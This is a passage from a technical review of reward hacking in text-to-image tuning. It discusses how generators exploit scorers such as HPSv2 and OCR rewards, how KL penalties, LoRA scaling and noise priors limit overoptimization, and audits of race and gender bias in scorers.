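Hong and colleagues made the broadest comparison of single scorers. They trained versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps. Each run used HPSv2 (which they call HPS), the object detector Grounding DINO, or the fine-tuned vision-language model ORM as its only reward.

Training the smaller generator on HPS raised its HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered its detector and ORM scores. Training it on the detector or on ORM steadily raised the score it was trained on but lowered its HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores. PickScore and two other general measures did not rise consistently under any reward. The larger generator behaved similarly. Training it on the detector raised its detector and ORM scores, which both depend on recognizable objects, but not its HPS, aesthetic or DeQA scores.

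The images were consistent with the numbers. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward, including a combination of HPS and the detector, also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

The colours and the malformed objects need different explanations. A scorer trained on people's choices may well have learned to reward vivid colour, as the second view suggests. Three scorers with such different purposes are much less likely to have all learned to reward bent rackets.

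### The test on 202 pairs

To find out how scorers treat malformed objects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people judged that one had artifacts and the other had none. A scorer got 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise, so guessing would average 0.5.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
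|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |

HPS, the detector and ORM have similar accuracies, but for different reasons. The detector seldom registers an artifact, and it gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. When its scores did differ, it favoured the clean image in 46 of 59 pairs.

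HPS never tied, but its rankings had almost nothing to do with the artifacts, since 108 out of 202 is within the range that coin tosses would produce. Some of its mistakes were large. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.2272 and the flawed one 0.2896. That is a gap of 6.2 points on HPSv2's usual scale, and the Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that more than 99% of people would choose the flawed image.

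The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, scoring the flawed image higher in 118 pairs and the other image higher in 84. If artifacts had no effect on its scores, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time. MANIQA, a network that rates image quality, did worse still, scoring the flawed image higher in 122 pairs. These results don't prove that either network rewards artifacts themselves, because the two images in a pair are separate pictures, and the flawed ones may also have had stronger colours or busier compositions.

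### Blindness and preference

A defect can leave the score unchanged or raise it, and the two cases affect tuning differently. Ideal KL-penalized tuning multiplies the odds of any property by the average $e^{r/\beta}$ of images with the property divided by the average for images without it. Suppose 10% of the reference model's images contain a malformed object (the figures here are invented). If the scores of malformed and well-formed images have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 and the share stays at 10%. If malformed objects add 0.2 to the score and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the share rises to about 45%.

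A scorer that can't detect a defect neither rewards nor penalizes it, so the defect can spread in two ways. It can accompany something the scorer rewards, as when the most vivid pictures happen to be the least well drawn. It can also appear by drift, because an update that improves lettering changes the rest of the picture too, and an undirected change to a good picture usually makes it worse. In GRPO, when all the images in a group have the same score, their advantages are all zero, so the reward can't correct the drift.

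Drift would explain why a KL penalty reduced text accuracy so little in *Flow-GRPO*, because the penalty would only have had to keep the rest of the image from changing. If blurred backgrounds had raised the OCR reward, a penalty strong enough to prevent them would probably have lowered the score more.

Because the scorers are blind to such defects, the malformed objects in Hong and colleagues' runs may have been there before tuning. None of the three rewards meaningfully changed the readings of an artifact detector that Hong and colleagues built for the study. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates how faithful images are to reality, they report 0.764 for the smaller generator before tuning and between 0.756 and 0.783 after tuning on a single scorer. Tuning seems to have failed to remove defects rather than created them. That is a shortcoming of the rewards, but it is weak evidence of reward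 hacking in the sense of a fall in quality.

A scorer can even improve features of an image that it can't detect. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied letters with missing or extra strokes. OCR software tends to read such letters as the correct ones because it is trained to recover a text's meaning. On English images, three OCR systems scored zero at counting malformed characters. The test is a little unfair, since the systems have no way of reporting a malformed letter, but it shows that an OCR reward contains no direct penalty for one.

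Tuning on an OCR reward nevertheless produced better-formed letters. For the generator FLUX.1, the share of well-formed characters rose from 67.2% to 97.6%, as measured by a model that Zhu and colleagues trained to spot malformed ones. Badly deformed letters presumably cause misreadings, so the reward penalized them indirectly. A better way of matching recognized words to the prompt raised the accuracy of the wording by another 4.2 points but left the share of well-formed characters at 97.6%. That share reached 98.8% only with a reward that detected malformed letters.

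### Why the same reward can help one generator and harm another

These results follow a simple rule. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the pressure that tuning applies, so that the ideal tuned distribution is $p_\lambda(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}$, and let $u(x)$ be a quality the scorer omits. The derivative of $\log p_\lambda(x)$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[r]$, and therefore

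$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[u] = \text{Cov}_{p_\lambda}(u, r)$$

As optimization pressure increases, a quality the scorer omits will rise as long as the higher-scoring images the generator currently makes tend to have more of it. This relationship can reverse during tuning, and the quality then falls. If the reward is file size, for example, a richly detailed scene might at first be both a better picture and a larger file, but past some point only static makes the file larger.

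Hong and colleagues' results for realism may be an instance. They used WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images.

| Tuned on | Realism, 1 billion parameters | Realism, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 |

Optimizing for HPS made the smaller generator more realistic and the larger one less so. Scores on a second benchmark, which rates clarity, authenticity and aesthetics together, also rose for the smaller generator and fell very slightly for the larger one. If realism is the true reward, then HPS worked as intended for the smaller generator and was hacked by the larger one.

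A plausible reason is that the smaller generator started out so poor that pictures with a higher HPS were mostly better in every respect, while the larger one had already made those gains and had only colour left to improve. But GPT-4o's grades are also a proxy, and two generators are too few to establish a pattern. The table still counts against the view that an incomplete scorer must do harm, since five of its six tuned generators have a realism score no more than 0.03 below the untuned model's.

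### A perfectly smooth scorer

A scorer that returns the average of an image's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, has no fragile directions, because an invisible change of 1/255 to every value moves the score by at most 1/255. Kim and Sim's remedy, which replaces an image's score with the lowest score among nearby images, would subtract nearly the same amount from every score and leave the ranking unchanged, with a blank white rectangle still at the top.

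The adversarial view implies that a smooth scorer should be much safer. Under the feature-visualization view, a smooth scorer can be hacked, but only if it has learned to reward something people don't want. Only the view that the scorer measures too little predicts hacking when the scorer is smooth and everything it rewards is desirable.

The text-recognition runs come closest to testing this, because legible words are desirable and the pictures still got worse. But nobody has measured how steep the OCR reward was during those runs. The missing experiment is to smooth the text reader, tune a generator on it without a KL penalty until text accuracy again reaches 0.93, and have people judge the backgrounds. If the backgrounds were as blurred and noisy as before, steepness could not have been the cause.

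## How far an exploit identifies a feature of the scorer

Offert describes how Gabriel Goh tried to infer a network's training data from optimized images. Goh searched for the pictures that Yahoo's pornography filter rated least pornographic. They showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, and Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as negative examples. But Goh used a learned generator for the search, and that generator may produce landscapes easily regardless of what the filter has learned. Inferring what a scorer rewards from a tuned generator's exploits is just as risky, because the generator can produce patterns that don't raise the score and never produce others that would.

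### What the generator contributes

Comparing images from before and after tuning doesn't fully remove the ambiguity that Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues see in learned priors, because the generator still affects which changes are easy to make.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) indicates the size of this effect. It tuned two generators that fill in missing parts of pictures, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. A scorer ranked 16 candidates for each prompt, and training moved the generator toward the best and away from the worst. GPT-4 then rated the colours of the results, giving higher numbers to more vivid ones.

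| Generator | Tuned with HPSv2 | Tuned with PickScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 81.3 | 70.6 | 10.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 |

Tuning with HPSv2 produced more vivid colours than tuning with PickScore on both generators, but the difference was nine times larger on BrushNet than on FLUX.1 Fill. BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant before tuning and became garish with HPSv2, while FLUX.1 Fill's were plain and became pleasing. An exploit on one generator may therefore be fairly good evidence of the direction of a scorer's preference but very poor evidence of its strength.

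### What the search never reaches

Policy-gradient training can reinforce only images that the generator produces. Suppose, for illustration, that a run samples 200,000 images and the scorer gives a huge score to a pattern found in one image per million. The chance of sampling the pattern at least once is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%, unless earlier updates make it more common. Training with the scorer's gradient can move the generator toward patterns it has not produced, but usually only if the small steps along the way also raise the score.

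A scorer's preference for a very common pattern is also hard to detect. If 98% of the reference model's images are in sharp focus, tuning can raise that share by at most two percentage points, however much the scorer rewards focus. So the absence of an exploit is weak evidence that a pattern doesn't affect the score.

### What the scorer inherits

PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same CLIP network, so a pattern that raises both scores may reflect something CLIP learned before either scorer was trained on people's choices. Running unmodified CLIP on the same images helps to separate what CLIP had already learned from what the scorers learned from those choices.

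Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) applied this control to 100 face photographs in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They used an image-editing network to change one of 40 attributes at a time, then correlated the strength of the edit with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference scorers, including PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). Attractiveness was not among CLIP's top five attributes, so the preference scorers probably learned to favour it from people's choices.

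People showed the same bias in a study with 47 participants. They tended to rank the faces they found more attractive as better images, even when comparing two real photographs, and even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality. A scorer can therefore reward a feature that has little to do with image quality and still predict people's choices correctly.

### Networks with misleading visualizations

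A more basic criticism of feature visualization is that the images it produces can be unrelated to how a network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by adding a small circuit to the image classifier Inception-V1. The circuit includes a detector that tells photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the output of a unit that responds to feathers. During visualization, it passes on a different unit's output, so the picture shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. With such circuits throughout the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

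Geirhos and colleagues used a second method that needs no detector. Visualizations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so they added units that switch on only when activations exceed the range photographs produce. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

They also tested an unmodified Inception-V1, since ordinary networks don't contain circuits designed to deceive. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations from a class's visualization were to those from photographs of the class. A score of 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. This similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A visualization and a photograph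 of a cat therefore both activate the "cat" output, but largely through different intermediate activations.

Their theoretical argument is that the extremes of a function say little about the rest of it. Suppose a search finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A reader who predicts the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

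Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction based on the two images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error, even if the reader knows that $f$ is a neural network. For any network, there is another that has the same extremes but makes the prediction wrong by at least this much.

The theorem is less of a problem for reward tuning, because a tuning run also yields scores for thousands of intermediate images. It also describes the worst case, and real scorers may be far from it. The result about routes is more worrying, because a feature such as saturated colour might raise the score of heavily tuned images by a route that ordinary pictures never use. Researchers could check this by comparing a scorer's activations, layer by layer, on tuned images and on high-scoring photographs.

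### Starting from a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues don't reject feature visualization. They recommend it for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them, and always together with other methods.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) replies to the result about routes by starting the search from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise. It maximizes

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|$$

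where $a$ is the target activation, $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations at a chosen layer. With a moderate $\lambda$, the results correlated with photographs of the target class even more closely than those photographs did with one another. The penalty builds in some of this similarity, because it keeps the activations close to a photograph's.

The benefit was small in a test where people picked which of two images strongly activated a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with highly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation, each with a standard error of about 5 points.

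Reward tuning also starts with a generator that makes realistic images, and a KL penalty keeps its output close to them. The criticism of visualizations therefore probably applies less to a lightly tuned generator than to one whose images have collapsed.

Starting from a realistic image can mislead in another way, because the changes show what would raise an output, which may not be what the network responded to in the original image. When *Feature Accentuation* exaggerated the "school bus" output on a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed a lot, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. Similarly, numbers written above turtles show that writing can raise a score, but not that the scores of ordinary pictures depend on writing.

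### Guessing a known concept from an image

The inference from picture to feature can be tested when the feature is already known. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, while studying where a vision-language model begins to represent text and images in similar ways. They took the vector that Gemma 3 produces for a word, such as "Jupiter", at one of its 34 layers. They then used Direct Ascent Synthesis, which builds an image from components at many resolutions, to make an image whose vector at that layer pointed in the same direction. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had no part in the search, to name what the image showed.

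When the question named the category, such as "animal", GPT-5 recognized the following shares of the images made at layer 1.

| Category | Concepts | Recognized at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 4 | about 70% |
| Animals | 10 | just over 50% |
| Activities | 10 | about 50% |
| Celebrations | 6 | about 30% |

Guessing among the four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Rates for nearly all categories fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly in later layers. Famous people and nationalities were almost never recognizable at any layer. When the question didn't name the category, only animals did reliably well, at about 45% for layers 1 and 5.

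A failure doesn't show that the concept is missing from the layer, since the search may have missed a good image. The rates do suggest that someone who looks at an exploit without a hint will often misread it. GPT-5 also recognized many images that people would find difficult.

Many of the images contained a written description of the concept instead of a picture of it, even at layer 1. This makes it more likely that exploits that use written text come from something vision-language models commonly learn rather than from a quirk of one scorer.

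### Controlled edits and placebos

The most direct check is to change only the suspected feature in a real photograph and see whether the score rises. Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 face photographs and 54 generated faces in small steps. On the generated faces, the LAION aesthetic predictor gave much higher scores to darker skin. On the photographs, it gave higher scores to lighter skin, and the effect was 6.5 times smaller. The effect for HPSv2 also changed direction between the two sets. A test on generated images alone would have given the wrong answer for both scorers.

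On the photographs, the aesthetic predictor mainly lowered the score for any change to the skin, lighter or darker. As a placebo, Xu then applied the same change in brightness to everything except the skin, and the penalty was about the same size. Without the placebo, a reader could easily have mistaken a penalty on edits for a preference about skin.

Another check is whether the pattern also raises the score from a held-out scorer, preferably one built from a different starting network. This can rule out a quirk of one network, but it can't show that people agree with the scorers. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, training on more data chosen by HPSv2 kept raising the scores from four public scorers, including the BLIP-based ImageReward, while GPT-4's ratings of the results eventually got much worse.

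*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a preference planted in a scorer's training data shows up in the images of a generator tuned with that scorer. To interpret an exploit, researchers have to do the reverse and infer an unknown preference from the images.

### An audit of race and gender

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, combined optimization with matched sets of images. They applied ReNO, which raises a score by adjusting the starting noise while keeping the generator fixed, to three fast generators. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They started from 1,800 noise samples whose images showed people of different apparent races. As a baseline, they optimized a fixed formula that is based on fine detail and not learned from data.

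The table shows how often the person in the picture changed to look White. The first column averages the rates for people who initially appeared Asian, Black or Latino.

| Reward | All three groups | Black subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19.9% | 5.7% |
| Fixed formula | 19.6% | 10.4% |

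A formula with no training data produced almost the same figure as PickScore's 21.0%, so that figure alone is not good evidence of a preference for White subjects. The rates for HPSv2 and ImageReward are about four times as high.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to lower the score. With HPSv2, the share of Black subjects who became White fell from 86.1% to 23.6%, and the share of White subjects who stayed White fell from 99.1% to 69.3%. If the generator's tendencies alone had caused the changes, reversing the search should have made little difference.

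The second part of the audit used matched sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally gave White subjects the highest scores and Asian subjects the lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". The scorers also tended to give men higher scores in occupations where most US workers are men, and women higher scores where most are women. The matches aren't perfect, since the pictures sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

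The starting images can't easily explain the results for HPSv2 and ImageReward. CLIP models both found the starting noise and labelled the people, so these images might lose their labels unusually easily. But the baseline used the same images and labels, and it changed far fewer labels.

Optimization also changed apparent gender. With ImageReward, 39% of female subjects came out looking male, compared with 9% for the baseline. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The audit measured this with full-body prompts that specified the person's gender and often an ordinary activity, such as holding a book. Examples show people losing their clothes or taking up sexualized poses. The audit didn't score matched pictures that differ only in clothing, so the evidence that PickScore rewards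 exposed skin itself is weaker than the evidence about race.

### Testing whether HPSv2 rewards saturation

In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator tuned on HPSv2 became severely oversaturated around step 160 while its score kept rising. This is consistent with HPSv2 rewarding saturation, but saturation might only accompany something else that raises the score.

HPSv2 could have learned from its training data to reward vivid colour, busy composition or both. *Follow-Your-Preference++* used GPT-4 to rate 1,000 image pairs from that data, and the preferred images scored 4.1 points higher for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition. In PickScore's data, both gaps were close to zero.

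Editing photographs separates the two, because the composition stays the same. In a colour system that describes each pixel by lightness $L$ and two colour values $a$ and $b$, the edit is

$$(L, a, b) \rightarrow (L,\, s a,\, s b)$$

An $s$ of 1.2 makes the colours 20% stronger and 0.8 makes them 20% weaker. The placebo rotates every hue by 11.5 degrees in either direction, which moves each colour as far as the 20% change does but leaves its strength the same. Photographs should be left out if the edits would push many of their pixels outside the range of displayable colours.

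Suppose the average changes in HPSv2 are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Edit | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Colours 20% stronger | +0.10 |
| Colours 20% weaker | −0.30 |
| Hues rotated, either direction | −0.10 |

The effect of saturation is half the difference between the first two rows, or 0.20. Their average, −0.10, matches the placebo and is the drop in score from editing the picture at all. If both saturation edits had lowered the score by 0.10, there would be no sign that HPSv2 rewards saturation, at least on photographs.

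GRPO can amplify a small effect such as 0.20 because it divides score differences by the standard deviation of scores within a group. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the extra colour raises an image's normalised score by 0.5. *Pref-GRPO* attributes the reward hacking it observed to this amplification of tiny differences.

Running other scorers on the same edits would help to find the source of the preference.

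| Scorer | What it shares with HPSv2 | Likely meaning if its score also rises |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified OpenCLIP | starting network | HPSv2 may have inherited the preference |
| PickScore | starting network | HPSv2's own training data may not be the cause |
| ImageReward | neither network nor training data | the preference may be common among scorers |

There is some reason to expect the last outcome. *EditReward* (2025), a scorer for edited images, gave one oversaturated picture 3.8 out of 4, while experts gave it 2.0. The prompts should vary too, since a request for muted colours ought to reverse the preference. In one example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 scored a colour image above a black-and-white one although the prompt asked for black and white.

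Researchers could find out how much saturation contributed to the tuning gain by reducing the tuned images' saturation to the reference model's average and scoring them again. If tuning had added 6 points and this reduction lowered the score by 1.5, saturation would directly explain at most about a quarter of the gain.

People would then compare the edited photographs in pairs, at several strengths of colour. If they also prefer colours that are 20% stronger, HPSv2's higher score for that increase is correct. The exploit begins at the strength where people start to prefer the less colourful version while the score continues to rise.

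## Whether regularization limits overoptimization

Overoptimization begins when people stop preferring the higher-scoring images, and the score doesn't show when that happens. Regularization restricts tuning, which may keep the generator from reaching that stage. Image priors serve the same purpose in feature visualization, and most of them have a counterpart in reward tuning.

| Image prior | Counterpart in reward tuning | What it restricts |
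|---|---|---|
| a learned generator | KL penalty | images the reference model rarely makes |
| shrinking pixel values toward the average | weight decay and LoRA scaling | the size of the weight changes |
| a natural starting image and few steps | early stopping | the length of the search |
| limits on a generator's input code | a penalty on unusual starting noise | noise the generator never saw in training |
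| random shifts and rotations | averaging the score over altered copies | patterns that depend on exact pixels |
| smoothing the image or its gradient | flattening the score | steep directions in the score |

### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Under the ideal tuned distribution for a KL penalty, He and colleagues write the odds of one image against another as

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

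Suppose the reference model is equally likely to make images $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_1$ scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned model makes $x_1$ about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as $x_2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so $x_2$ practically disappears. This is a good outcome only if $x_1$ is the better picture rather than an exploit.

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scorer's units. If researchers multiply HPSv2's raw scores by 100, a gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of one point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the raw gap gives odds of 1.1 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring image, and the multiplied gap gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

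An invented example shows how $\beta$ affects quality. The reference model makes ordinary images 90% of the time, better images 9% of the time, and images that exploit the reward 1% of the time. Their reward scores are 0, 1 and 1.5, and their true quality is 0, 1 and −1.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 4% | 0.17 |
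| 0.5 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 94% | −0.89 |

Average quality rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, as it does over a long training run. The share of exploits grows throughout, so no value of $\beta$ keeps the improvement and removes the exploits. The penalty only determines how far along this curve the generator ends up, and a developer still needs a measure of quality other than the score to choose a good value.

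Under the formula, a KL penalty better protects qualities that don't affect the score, because two images with equal scores keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference model. The penalty can therefore stop drift in those qualities, as it seems to have done in *Flow-GRPO*'s text-recognition run. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, the penalty only slowed the hacking, perhaps because the scorer rewarded the patterns that spread.

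*Flow-GRPO* also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists scores for that run with and without the penalty.

| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.34 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Tuned without a KL penalty | 23.41 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| Tuned with a KL penalty | 23.31 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

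The penalty reduced the gain in PickScore by about a tenth. With the penalty, ImageReward ended slightly higher and the aesthetic score ended lower, but both rose well above the untuned level with or without it. These held-out scores show no clear reward hacking for the penalty to prevent, so only human judgements could show whether it improved the images.

### What the penalty costs in learning speed

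The penalty weakens learning well before it stops it. For a given image, the push on its probability depends on

$$r(x) - \beta \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

compared with the average of the same quantity over all images. Take the two equally likely images again, one point apart, with $\beta = 0.5$. When the odds of the higher-scoring image have risen to 2.7, half of the original push remains. At 7.4 there is none left.

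He et al. describe the same effect in real training. As the generator improves, it moves away from the reference model, and the penalty can come to dominate the training objective. The updates then shrink even if the generator could still improve without exploiting the reward. The penalty also discourages good images that the reference model rarely makes, along with the exploits. In their toy experiment with a small network, a large $\beta$ kept the reward from rising much.

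Their remedy is to replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the tuned generator. This speeds up learning, but it also weakens the original anchor. If every round reached its optimum, the distribution after $k$ rounds would be

$$p_k(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{k r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the ideal distribution for a penalty of $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would reach the same distribution as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, with odds of 22,000 instead of the 7.4 from one round at $\beta = 0.5$. In practice, a round usually ends before it reaches the optimum, so the anchor moves more slowly. Even so, the scheme limits how fast the generator changes much more than how far it can eventually go. He and colleagues combine it with a penalty on only the images whose scores look least trustworthy, which requires extra scorers.

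*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced reward hacking in another tuning method, DiffusionNFT. With the penalty, the paper's example images have fewer blank white backgrounds, and the reward stayed high. The background is probably another quality that the scorer does not measure.

### Early stopping and smaller weight changes

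Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit overoptimization in DRaFT. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out scorer.

- Early stopping uses a checkpoint from earlier in the run.
- LoRA scaling finishes the run and then shrinks the weight changes. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix and $BA$ is what LoRA adds to it, the scaled weights are $W_0 + \alpha BA$ with $\alpha$ below 1.
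- KL regularization adds the squared difference between the tuned and original models' noise predictions to the training loss.

LoRA scaling worked best. It also lets a developer try many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas each strength of the KL penalty needs its own run. Clark and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.75$ for one set of published samples from a generator tuned on several scorers. They had also applied weight decay during training, which pulls the LoRA matrices toward zero and so the generator toward its original weights. Weight decay helped slightly but wasn't critical.

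Early stopping and LoRA scaling both give a model between the original and the fully tuned one, so it isn't obvious why one should do better. Scaling may have an advantage because an early checkpoint contains only what raised the score fastest, while a scaled-down final model keeps a weaker form of everything the full run learned, including later changes that may be real improvements. The comparison can't confirm this, and PickScore is a lenient test of it because it shares its starting network with HPSv2.

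The comparison also puts the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step. In their own tests, the images barely changed when they used the tuned weights for only the last few steps of generation and the original weights before that. The tuned weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to have a substantial effect. A penalty on only the last step therefore leaves most of the drift unpenalized.

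*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) adds up the penalty over several steps of a video generator instead:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \omega'_t\, \|v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x_t, t)\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the velocity that each model predicts and $\omega'_t$ is a weight for each step. The divergence from the original model stayed low and stable during training, but the penalty is designed to keep it low, so this isn't separate evidence that the videos were better. Rerunning Clark and colleagues' comparison with this version of the penalty would show whether LoRA scaling still works better.

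Clark and colleagues also tried 95% dropout in the aesthetic predictor and a reward for variety, but neither satisfactorily fixed the collapse to a single image. For the variety reward, they paired up the images in each training batch and rewarded the distance between the two images in each pair, measured either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. This reward depends only on how much the images differ, so a batch of different exploits can score as well as a batch of good pictures.

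An older method, TDPO-R, gives each denoising step its own reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), where they complained that there was little quantitative evidence for either early stopping or KL penalties. TDPO-R trains a small network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the unfinished image. The reward for each step is the final score minus the critic's prediction. TDPO-R also resets the critic's active neurons at regular intervals, because these seemed to retain what the critic had learned too early. Resetting the inactive neurons made overoptimization worse.

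"Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models" plots ImageReward against the aesthetic score for models tuned on the aesthetic predictor, to compare methods at the same training score. At equal aesthetic scores, TDPO-R kept ImageReward higher than a KL penalty did. This is the right kind of comparison because a method can't look safer merely by learning more slowly. But the main training set was 45 animal names, and the evidence for the advantage over a KL penalty comes from one pair of scorers.

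### Keeping the starting noise typical

*ReNO* searches for a better starting noise $\varepsilon$ for each image. It uses generators that turn noise into an image in one step, so the gradient passes through the generator only once and doesn't explode. A search takes 20 to 50 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for DOODL with a 50-step generator.

A generator has only learned to handle noise drawn from a bell curve, so the search might move to noise for which the generator makes poor images. *ReNO* therefore adds a term that depends on the norm of the noise, its overall length as a vector:

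$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the noise. Up to a constant, $K$ is the log-probability of the norm of a random sample. Writing $\rho$ for the norm and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{d-1}{\rho} - \rho = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \sqrt{d-1}$$

For a 512 × 512 image, Stable Diffusion's noise has 16,384 values, and the probability density of its norm peaks at about 128. A penalty based on the probability of the noise itself, rather than of its norm, would pull the noise toward the mode at zero, which is very unlike a typical sample.

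Near the peak, $K$ falls by about the square of the norm's distance from 128. *ReNO* multiplies $K$ by 0.01, so a norm of 130 lowers the objective by only 0.04, while a norm of 140 lowers it by 1.4. The second reduction is large relative to ImageReward, which enters the objective with a weight of 1 and mostly ranges from −2 to 2.

The penalty restricts only the length of the noise vector, not its pattern. If all 16,384 values were exactly 1, the norm would be $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ and the penalty would be almost zero. Real noise never looks like that, and a generator would probably produce a strange image from it.

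The search also stops after 50 steps, both to save time and to protect image quality, because fully optimizing the noise might produce an adversarial image that exploits the scorers. *ReNO* clips each gradient to a length of 0.1 and uses a learning rate of 5 for images of this size. With momentum, 50 steps could still move the noise by up to about 205 if every gradient pointed the same way. Two unrelated noise samples are only about 181 apart, so these settings don't guarantee that the search stays near its start. In practice the gradients must partly cancel, since the final image keeps many details of the first one.

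These limits seem to work fairly well. In a user study, people preferred images from the one-step generator SD-Turbo with *ReNO* to those without it 77% of the time. The search also made images from different noise samples more varied, whereas tuning the generator's weights tends to make them more alike. Each search starts from its own noise, so an exploit that works for one image doesn't automatically spread to the others. But all the experiments use the same penalty weight, and the main ones add up scores from several scorers, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes.

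Reward hacking still occurred with some scorers. When *ReNO* optimized the aesthetic predictor's score, the score went up but the pictures did not always look better. With CLIP similarity as the only scorer, the images fitted their prompts better, but their aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.48. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used *ReNO* in their race and gender audit. After optimization with HPSv2, most of the people who had looked Asian, Black or Latino looked White. Those images can still look natural, so a prior that keeps images natural does not necessarily prevent this change.

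### Averaging the score over altered copies

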